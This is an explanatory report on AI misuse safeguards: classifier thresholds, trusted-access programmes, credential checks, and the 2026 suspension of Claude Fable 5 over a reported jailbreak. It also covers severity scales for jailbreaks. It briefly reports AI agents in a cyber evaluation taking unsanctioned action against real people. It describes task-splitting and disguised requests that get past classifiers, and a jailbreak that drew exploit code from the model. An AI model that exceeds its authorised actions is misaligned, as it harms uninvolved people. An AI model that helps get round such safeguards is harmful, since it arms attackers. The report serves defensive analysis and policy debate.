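A guarded model may fail to help an attacker because the guardrails work or because the model lacks the ability. If only the guardrails prevent it from helping, an attacker who finds a jailbreak or steals the weights may get that help. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a post from FAR.AI, therefore calls on companies to publish results both with and without guardrails.

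The post illustrates the point with models from 2024. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests, so they looked similar with guardrails on. FAR.AI had no access to versions without guardrails, so it estimated their abilities from harmless questions that tested related knowledge. On these questions, o1 scored at least 70% and Gemini about 45%, so o1 would probably be more useful to an attacker if both sets of guardrails failed.

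Anthropic's June card allows a more direct comparison of guarded and unguarded access. With guardrails off, the model behind Fable 5 built a complete exploit in 88.4% of 250 attempts on known Firefox flaws. When Fable 5's classifiers detect such work, an older model, Opus 4.8, normally takes over, and it succeeded in 8.8% of attempts. The gap shows how much an attacker could gain by getting past the classifiers, though the guarded product still has some offensive ability.

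Anthropic also reports that the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs on another exploit-building test, after an average of 27 turns. An evaluator would want to know how much useful work the model had done by then. The runs were ordinary capability tests in which nobody was trying to avoid detection, so the figure shows only that the classifiers recognise undisguised exploit-building. A red team is needed to test whether they still recognise it when an attacker hides it.

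### How much access outside evaluators should get

Outsiders can't test a closed model without its safeguards, as this comparison requires, unless the developer lets them. Some developers do; Anthropic, for example, says it gives external evaluators versions of its models with harmlessness training, without it, or both. But access varies. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week to assess Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

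The main argument for deeper access is that it reduces false negatives, which are dangers that evaluators miss. Guardrails can hide what a model can do, and rate limits can leave evaluators with too few runs for a reliable result. Access to a model's internals lets them search for weaknesses they might never find by sending requests. More time and information can also prevent false alarms, because evaluators can rerun a test or discover that it was faulty. Governments and customers also have better reason to believe a company's claims when outsiders can check them.

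Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. Black-box access with minimal information might suit a minor update. Grey-box access with substantial information would suit a model with significantly greater abilities. White-box access with comprehensive information would suit the largest advances, or cases where the release decision depends on the result. They link these levels to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

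The security objection is that every evaluator is a possible attacker or a possible target for attackers, which is the concern behind RUSI's matrix. An evaluator who studies the classifiers learns how to get around them, and a dishonest one could use an unguarded model for a cyberattack. People who test several companies' models may accidentally pass secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with measures such as activity logs, secure rooms and interfaces that let evaluators analyse a model's internals without receiving the weights. Some of the more advanced privacy tools are not yet efficient enough for developers to rely on them for large models.

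Honest evaluators can cause harm too. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. On 1 October it described security improvements to its testing and the remaining work. The incident strengthens the case for requiring evaluators to contain the models they test, especially versions without guardrails.

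The objection is strongest against giving evaluators model weights or details of the classifiers, and much weaker against giving them more time. A third week with the same interface reveals few new secrets, although it takes up the developer's staff and may delay a release. Developers could therefore fix the shortage of time, one of the most common weaknesses in outside testing, with little added risk to security.

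## Choosing guardrails to fit the threat

A team turns a threat model into guardrails by asking, for each finding, what would have stopped that attacker. Each guardrail stops only some kinds of attack. Refusal training is unlikely to stop an injected instruction to publish a software package, because developers ask agents to publish packages every day. An identity check won't stop it either, because the person who wrote the instruction has no account.

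### From findings to guardrails

If subscribers might ask for malware directly, the team needs refusal training and classifiers. Input classifiers check the request, and output classifiers check the answer, which may be recognisably dangerous even when the attacker has disguised the request.

Limiting permissions is the most dependable guardrail for an agent that reads untrusted text, because the limits apply even when a prompt injection goes undetected.

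People who copy a model, or split a harmful task into innocent pieces as in Brown and colleagues' benchmark, send requests that each look harmless. The team needs rate limits to counter them, and monitoring that compares many requests and accounts. Dual-use work needs identity checks, because a penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems, makes the same requests as a criminal. If the weights may leak, the team should also consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

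For the invented coding company, the findings lead to these choices:

| Finding | Chat app | API with fine-tuning | Agent in a repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks for malware | Refusal training; classifiers on questions and answers | The same, with the answer classifier also covering customers' fine-tuned versions | The same, plus a check on commands before the agent runs them |
| A stranger plants instructions | Low priority, because the app only produces text | Safe defaults and warnings for customers who connect tools | No access to publishing credentials; a person approves each merge |
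| Someone copies the model or splits up a task | Limits per account; comparison of accounts that share a payment method | Limits per key; reports from customers about their own users | Review of whole sessions as well as single commands |
| A security tester needs dual-use help | Refusal, with directions to the vetted programme | Identity checks; relaxed guardrails for approved projects only | Relaxed guardrails only in repositories that the customer has shown it controls |
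| Someone steals the weights | Tight control of the weights; possibly filtered training data | The same | The same |

The company may reasonably decide against filtering attack techniques out of the training data, because a coding model that has never seen how attackers exploit software would probably be worse at fixing vulnerabilities. If the company can make only one change this month, it should probably limit the agent's permissions, which blocks no innocent questions and reduces the worst damage identified in the threat model.

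The team also has to decide what to do when a guardrail detects something. SC Media quotes OpenAI as saying it may block the output, send the request to a safer or less capable model, or refer the case for enforcement, where both software and people review it. Blocking suits clear violations, but a less capable model is better for doubtful cases because an innocent user still gets some help.

Some findings call for measures outside the AI system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, stresses in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that technical safeguards against biological misuse need complementary measures across society.

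### Which guardrails have evidence behind them

The August 2026 report shared by GovAI divides current safeguards against extreme misuse into five practices. Developers filter the training data and train the model further to make it safer. Before release, they evaluate the model and use the results to set release conditions and design the other safeguards. Once the model is in use, they monitor it and control who has access. The public evidence for these practices is uneven.

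*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied data filtering as a safeguard for open models. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, the lead author writes that simple filtering seems effective at keeping unsafe knowledge out of a model, although it has limitations. By contrast, a milder form of filtering made little difference to OpenAI's gpt-oss. O'Brien also reports seeing few published results on filtering from the developers of open models.

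The evidence on classifiers is the most direct, because developers pay people to attack them and publish the results. Classifiers are also becoming cheaper to run. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of new papers, reports that developers can cut the cost and the error rate by combining a classifier with a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal state.

The public evidence on monitoring consists mostly of the campaigns that developers have caught. There is even less public evidence on access control, and Anterola and colleagues had to guess how much each release condition reduces exposure.

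Since no single safeguard is reliable, developers combine several, a strategy called defence in depth. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes safeguards applied during training, at deployment and through monitoring after deployment. If a classifier misses 1% of harmful requests and account monitoring misses 10% of those that remain, only one in a thousand gets past both. But this calculation assumes the two fail independently. An attacker who splits a task into innocent requests and spreads them over many accounts may defeat both at once. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* summarises the overall finding that, as of late 2025, safeguards had improved but were still fragile against sophisticated attacks and complex tasks.

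A year later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's own layers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use it outside research, and another before public release. Outside parties test the most capable models and their protections against misuse, and OpenAI says it held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its standards. It now monitors "most" external use. A threat modeller would want to know which uses are unmonitored, because an attacker would prefer them.

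### The price of a threshold

A classifier typically scores each request for how likely it is to be harmful, and the system blocks everything above a threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold stops more attackers but also more innocent users. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* acknowledges that no system can guarantee to prevent all cybersecurity misuse without severely affecting defensive uses.

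When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block mostly innocent ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones would block 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 innocent ones, so only about one blocked request in a thousand would be harmful. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be a thousand times lower, at about 0.001%.

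People can't check 100,000 flags a day. At five minutes each, that would take over a thousand reviewers working eight-hour shifts. A second, more careful classifier could check them instead. If it recognised 95% of the harmful requests that reached it and wrongly blocked 1% of the innocent ones, the two together would stop 94 harmful requests and block about 1,000 innocent ones. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, since both classifiers may well wrongly flag the same innocent requests.

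The developer can also move the threshold. Suppose a higher one reduces false alarms to 0.1% but catches only 90% of harmful requests. The service then stops 90 harmful requests a day and blocks 10,000 innocent ones. Going back to the lower threshold would stop nine more harmful requests and block 90,000 more innocent ones, or 10,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. If a wrongful block costs the user a dollar's worth of time, stopping each additional harmful request costs $10,000. That is worth spending to prevent a request from advancing a biological attack, but far too much to prevent a mediocre phishing email. The threshold should therefore depend on the harm the threat model predicts, and a developer may want a different one for each subject.

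An average false-alarm rate also hides which users are affected. If 500,000 of the 10 million requests concern computer security and all the false alarms fall on them, the classifier wrongly blocks one security request in five and no requests on other subjects.

### Anthropic's four categories of cyber use

Anthropic trains the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to distinguish four categories of cybersecurity work, based on how much each benefits attackers and defenders.

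| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow in general, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
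| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a false alarm |

Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques in the prohibited category, but it blocks them because they can do so much harm and often appear in real attacks. The categories don't cover every crime that involves a computer. Fraud without malware, for example, is outside the classifiers' scope, so a threat modeller should check whether another safeguard covers it.

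The precaution in the third row is what Anthropic calls the "safety margin". Anthropic sets the threshold well below the point where requests start to seem dangerous, so a request has to look clearly safe to pass. The margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign work. A wider margin causes more false alarms but lets fewer dangerous requests through. Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

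For vulnerability finding, the line between high and low risk depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find and fix flaws that many other models could also find, because defenders gain more from that than attackers do. When a competitor releases a better model, some flaws should move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one. This fits the idea of uplift well, but it must be hard to apply. Someone who asks a model to check a file usually doesn't know what is wrong with it, so the request alone can't show whether the flaw is easy to find.

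The second category is the one that identity checks could open to verified users. Anthropic says a legitimate penetration test differs from a crime in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and a classifier can't verify either.

### OpenAI's trusted access programme

In an April 2026 action plan, OpenAI argued that the best way to reduce the risk was to equip trusted defenders faster than adversaries could adapt. It had already announced a trusted access programme but, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, was still working out the "right boundary" between abilities for everyone and those for vetted users. It has changed that boundary several times since.

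OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access in May. Everyone got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Vetted defenders got the same model with fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware and checking that a security update works. Safeguards still blocked them from credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. A smaller group, responsible for critical infrastructure, got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive and did not intend to be much more capable.

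Two sample requests from OpenAI show how the levels differ. The first asked for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw. The default version declined, and the version for vetted defenders wrote it. The second asked the model to try the exploit on a live server. The version for vetted defenders offered a defensive check instead, while GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the exploit tool and tested it on a local server. As published by OpenAI, the request did not mention permission from the server's owner. At the most permissive level, preventing misuse therefore depends heavily on whom OpenAI has admitted and how well it monitors them.

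In August, OpenAI expanded its Daybreak cybersecurity programme with two tiers, Blue and Red, and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for the Red tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed a set of requests for advanced work, such as developing exploit chains.

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
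| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves its trained refusals in place. The tiny difference between the first two rows suggests that the model's own refusals account for nearly all the blocking of advanced requests. The test doesn't show how much Blue helps with everyday defence, for which OpenAI recommends it. It also counts only whether a model responded, so it measures permissiveness, not how well OpenAI keeps attackers out.

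OpenAI controls access through identity verification, account security rules, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. From 1 September it required a hardware security key for every individual account in Daybreak. Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they plan to do. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

By late November the tiers depended on the model as well as the customer, as OpenAI sets out on its help page:

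| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
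| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

A defender with only Blue approval therefore gets standard safeguards on the newest models. OpenAI has also narrowed who can get Red. In August it offered both tiers to approved individuals and organisations. Individuals can now apply only for Blue, although a few may have Red as an exception. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, has the tightest conditions. Only a small number of approved customers get it at first, because of concern that it could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, which is a guardrail inside the model in addition to the checks on the customer.

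After approval, an administrator must still switch Daybreak on for particular people or projects, and the user must then enable it for the request. Customers may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell the access or build it into products for others. However, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that some companies, including IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike, may put the models into security products and services. OpenAI handles such uses through a separate partner programme. A threat model of Daybreak would need to include the partners' customers, whom OpenAI may know much less about.

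### Matching credentials to answers

Daybreak grants customers access in one field, cybersecurity. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a more general system that would decide access separately for each kind of answer. For example, a virologist with the right credentials could get advanced help with virology but not with exploits.

Wybitul starts from a weakness in existing methods. Removing knowledge from a model removes it for everyone. Refusal training and classifiers can take context into account, but they get that context from the conversation, where an attacker can write anything. Verified employment is much harder to fake than a written claim about where someone works.

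In the proposed system, the developer defines categories of risky content, classifiers detect whether an answer falls into one of them, and the system checks whether the user has the credentials for that category. In the first version, ordinary questions and general programming would need no verification. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity, users would need an email address at a recognised institution and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for it. Outside companies that already verify identities would do the checking.

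If the classifier is confident that an answer is in a risky category and the user lacks the credentials, the system refuses and names the verification required. In borderline cases, it answers but keeps extra logs for later review. It answers verified users and logs in the background. The system would still refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone.

Wybitul also suggests building the classifier into the model. During training, examples from a risky field would change only a small "expert" module, and a gate would learn to open whenever the model needed that knowledge. If the gate opened during an answer, the system would check the user's credentials before continuing. This would stop attackers from exploiting the gap in ability between a powerful model and a weaker classifier monitoring it. The design has not been tested, and Wybitul notes that researchers have yet to show that the technique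 works in larger language models.

The access rules don't depend on that design and could run on existing classifiers. They would make it harder to split up a task, because an attacker would need credentials for each piece that fell into a risky category. The attacker could still use pieces that looked too ordinary for any category. Widening the categories would catch more of these pieces but would also require more innocent people to prove who they are, so the developer faces the same trade-off as with a threshold.

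The word "solve" in the title is too strong. A credential shows where someone works, but a researcher at a respected laboratory can still have bad intentions, and an attacker can take over a researcher's email account. An attacker can also learn which credential to steal from a refusal that names the missing one. Even so, checking credentials gives a developer useful evidence that it couldn't get from the conversation.

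### Objections to trusted access

Bianco (2026), a security specialist at Cisco's Talos research group, argues in *The safety penalty* that guardrails slow defenders more than attackers, because attackers can choose an open model that doesn't refuse. Hugging Face lost time this way when it had to switch to GLM-5.2 to investigate its breach, and most organisations lack the expertise to change models even that quickly.

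This objection is strongest for work such as analysing logs and malware. Such work offers attackers little, and Anthropic classes it as benign, so a refusal there is a failure of the classifier or a side effect of the safety margin. The objection is weaker for building new exploits. Bianco says that open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, but Epoch AI estimated in October that the best closed models were still several months ahead in cybersecurity. Guardrails can keep that advantage from attackers for a while. Trusted access could satisfy both concerns if defenders get approval before they need it, since an organisation that applies during a break-in will probably be too late. Bianco advises tracking how often a model refuses and having a fallback ready.

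Trusted access also favours large organisations. An independent researcher who finds flaws in widely used software can't apply for Daybreak Red, however good their work is. Among other factors, OpenAI considers whether an applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which a major security vendor can show more easily than a town council or a small charity. According to its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits, which should help those who can't afford the service but not those who are ineligible. Wybitul accepts that unequal access is an unavoidable drawback of such a system, and hopes that better ways of verifying people will reduce it.

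Vetted users give up some privacy as well. They have to prove who they are, and the developer may keep a record of sensitive work. A security firm's requests can describe weaknesses that its clients haven't fixed yet, so anyone who stole the logs would have a list of targets. OpenAI's option not to retain customers' data is separate from Daybreak approval, and a project that uses this option with GPT-6 Cyber must also set up a system called Private Safety Processing. If outside companies verified identities, as Wybitul suggests, they, rather than the AI developer, would need to store the documents.

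A vetted account is also a more attractive target than an ordinary one. By OpenAI's figures, someone who took over a Red account could move from a model that completed 1.5% of advanced requests to one that completed 95%. Hardware keys protect logins but not API keys, so for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also checks that API requests come from an approved internet address. This prevents a stolen key from working anywhere else.

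Leaving the relaxed guardrails off by default helps too. In the earlier example, the coding company expected ten leaks a year from its vetted firms' 10,000 keys. If only 500 of those keys belonged to projects with relaxed guardrails switched on, the company should expect one serious leak every two years. None of these measures stops an employee of a vetted firm from misusing the access. To detect such misuse, the developer may need to ask the firm which systems it has permission to test.

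## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, released to the public, had the strongest guardrails Anthropic had ever put on a model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer guardrails and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either form, and Anthropic shut both down for all customers. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after more than two weeks of talks about how much one reported jailbreak mattered.

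### One model, two releases

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so only its guardrails keep those abilities from the public. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the guardrails.

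If the guardrails failed completely, anyone with an account would have roughly what the Glasswing partners had. A partial failure might give an attacker almost nothing. Anthropic distinguishes three degrees of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request that the classifiers block only because of their wide safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic had warned at launch that it probably couldn't make any model immune to jailbreaks, so it expected people to find some.

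### From the report to the shutdown

CNAS reports that within days of the launch, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic's account mentions only Amazon. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, from both models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. According to CNAS, the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

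The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A phone number or payment card may suggest where a customer lives but doesn't establish citizenship. Anthropic therefore switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone and left its other models running. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and says AI developers and their customers now have to consider whether they need nationality checks.

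Nationality is also a crude way to identify attackers. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, and most foreign users pose no threat. The full shutdown did stop American criminals, but it also took Mythos 5 away from partners using it for defence. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5's return to some US organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* says these organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure, so some of the defenders most important to the public went without the model for two weeks.

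### What the Amazon researchers found

Anthropic described the evidence in more detail over time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that this had identified a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw. The addition is significant because an exploit is closer to an attack than a list of flaws is, and exploit development falls in a category that Anthropic intends its classifiers to block.

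Anthropic tested whether less capable models could do the same, and reports that many of them found the same flaws, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic had said in its first statement that other public models could find the flaws without a jailbreak. If so, an attacker would have gained nothing by using Fable 5.

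The test is good evidence that the outputs in the report were ordinary, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless. A small model's success on easy flaws doesn't show what Fable 5 might have found with the same technique in harder code. The flaws were also already known, so some models' training data may have included descriptions of them, which would make the flaws a poor test of any model's ability, including Fable 5's.

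Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs Luta Security, read a copy of the report that Anthropic gave her and agreed with the company. She said that Anthropic wasn't paying her. Her opinion is more credible because she had seen the evidence, although Anthropic chose whom to show it to. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), Moussouris says the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she argues that a developer can't remove a model's ability to help with this work without making it worse at repairing software. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, blamed non-technical decision-makers who had heard for months that models able to craft cyberattacks were uniquely dangerous. Willison wrote that they now looked ready to ban any model that could help people secure their code.

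### Two readings of the same evidence

Much less of the government's reasoning is public. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. According to CNAS, the administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". That is a reason to believe the jailbreak existed, but it doesn't show how dangerous it was.

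A fuller case for the order would start from the model that Fable 5 shared with Mythos 5. Fable 5 had the abilities that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5, and researchers had got around its guardrails within days. On this view, even a trivial bypass was important because the next technique might let through something serious. A false alarm would interrupt service for some weeks, while a missed universal jailbreak could give criminals Mythos 5's abilities. The order also covered Mythos 5 itself, which suggests that officials worried about who could use these abilities at all, since a jailbreak of Fable 5 has no bearing on partners who already had the less restricted version.

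Anthropic judged the risk by what this jailbreak would add to the tools attackers already had, and by that measure it was close to zero. It objected that every model with safeguards has narrow jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models for them would stop nearly all new releases. It had also spent thousands of hours on testing before launch, with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute among the testers. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

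On the available evidence, Anthropic's reading of the report is more convincing. The precautionary argument justifies urgent investigation of a bypass, but if any bypass at all justified a recall, Fable 5 could never have gone on sale. The government also lifted the controls after Anthropic fixed one technique, which would be surprising if officials believed that the guardrails as a whole couldn't hold. However, officials may have lifted the controls because of the wider commitments that Anthropic made at the same time.

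Several of the facts behind this judgement still come from one party:

| Point | Who reports it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The Commerce Department sent the directive | Anthropic received it | A US official confirmed it to Bloomberg |
| The letter gave no specific reasons | Anthropic | CNAS repeats Anthropic's description of the evidence as verbal |
| The flaws were minor and already known | Anthropic | Moussouris read the report and considered the prompts defensive |
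| Weaker models could produce the same results | Anthropic, from its own tests | The report gives outsiders something to check, but only if they can obtain it |
| Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access | CNAS | Anthropic says it "moved quickly" |
| The new classifier stops the technique | Anthropic, from its own tests | Anthropic says government testers rated the guardrails highly |

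### The settlement

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could also reproduce the report's results, so the classifier does little to keep those results from anyone. It makes more sense as a precaution in case the technique would have worked on harder problems.

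The 99% figure applies to one technique. An attacker who reworded the requests might succeed more often, so testing reworded versions would better show how well the fix works.

Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how many more. This is close to what Moussouris had predicted. Although the model is still capable of this work, some programmers now have to use an older model for it.

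The Commerce Department ordered the suspension, but Anthropic also says that the department's own testers, at CAISI, examined the old and new guardrails and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The public doesn't know when CAISI reached this view or whether it had any part in the decision.

On 29 July, FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an independent test of how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four leading models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, but the guardrails of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. The result supports Anthropic's claim that its guardrails were strong by the industry's standards, although the version tested may have included the new classifier. It also means that the model the government suspended in June was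 probably one of the best guarded on the market. Officials could reply that a jailbroken Fable 5 would be more dangerous than a jailbroken Grok 4.5.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their guardrails, and to assign technical staff to help officials test them. It said it would notify officials of significant jailbreaks and misuse, share its fixes so that they could test them, and show them its threat reports before publication. It also agreed to take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse set up under an executive order of 2 June, provide teams and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary security standard for the industry.

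Anthropic opened a reporting programme for outside researchers on HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive reports of security flaws. The company is also creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

Early access alone would probably not have prevented this dispute, because the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release. The two sides had no agreed method for judging how serious a jailbreak was, and Anthropic and CNAS each proposed one.

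### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic outlined its scale for judging future jailbreaks on 30 June and published a fuller draft within days. It had worked on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, including the company whose researchers found the jailbreak. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
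|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack the technique works for | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works on the first or second try |
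| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain concerns knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill with language models. A technique that impressed professional hackers but needed an expert prompter would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. Capability gain falls if the model mixes good answers with bad ones and the attacker needs expertise to tell them apart.

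The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. For example, Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack, of the sort found in common tutorials, as CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

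If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or widely known it is. For any other jailbreak, the sum gives a provisional level that the assessor can raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include the lack of any quick fix, the possibility of combining the jailbreak with others, and an especially dangerous output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. For jailbreaks in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

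If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything in the report. But the scale leaves open whether assessors should score only the reported outputs or also consider what the technique might produce on other code, which was the question that mattered most in June. Considering other code could lead to a higher score. Requiring assessors to try the technique on harder problems before scoring it would help to close this gap.

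### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have had a way into many systems that nobody was yet defending. If a jailbroken current model finds Log4Shell, the gain is zero, because every scanner can detect the flaw and descriptions of it are everywhere. The jailbreak falls to CJS-0 because the baseline has changed, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

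A jailbreak's score is therefore valid only for the date of the assessment and the tools the assessor used for comparison. Open models are several months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, according to recent estimates, so a score based on a new ability may be out of date within a year.

A lower score also doesn't always mean the world is safer. The baseline for Log4Shell moved partly because attackers got better tools and partly because defenders learned to find and fix the flaw. If only the attackers' tools had improved, the capability gain from the jailbreak would still have fallen to zero while the total danger rose. As with open models, a threat modeller should record the total danger as well as the score.

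### The CNAS recommendations

CNAS published its proposals on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. The CNAS scale also has four axes, but it is for the government to use and isn't limited to cybersecurity.

| CNAS axis | Range, from least to most serious | Closest axis in Anthropic's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | One prompt; many prompts in one field; many prompts across several fields | Breadth |
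| Depth | A single exchange; a longer conversation; a long task by an agent | None |
| Unlocks | Minor or already available abilities; severe harm that was otherwise out of reach | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | One sophisticated team; moderately capable groups sharing methods; a published technique; a published prompt | Discoverability, and partly ease of weaponisation |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that works for one answer may fail during a task that takes an agent hours, and many serious cyberattacks need sustained help. Anthropic's scale can reflect this only indirectly, through the other axes. CNAS doesn't combine its scores into an overall level, so two officials could agree on all four axes and still disagree on how serious the jailbreak is.

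The scale is one of four recommendations. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to meet model providers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders are ahead. The two agencies would run a permanent process for reported jailbreaks, reproducing each attack and its variants, testing it on other companies' models, assessing its severity, sharing the findings within government and deciding when to make it public. CNAS also recommends that the government match its response to the risk. The options range from fixing the single jailbreak, through wider guardrail corrections and identity checks, to ending public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences.

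In June, this process would have let officials find out for themselves whether weaker models could do the same. Instead, Anthropic ran the comparison, on a report about its own product. If officials had got the same results, the mildest response on the CNAS list, a fix for the one jailbreak, would have seemed the natural choice. But CNAS doesn't say which scores should lead to which response, so officials could still have chosen to end public access.

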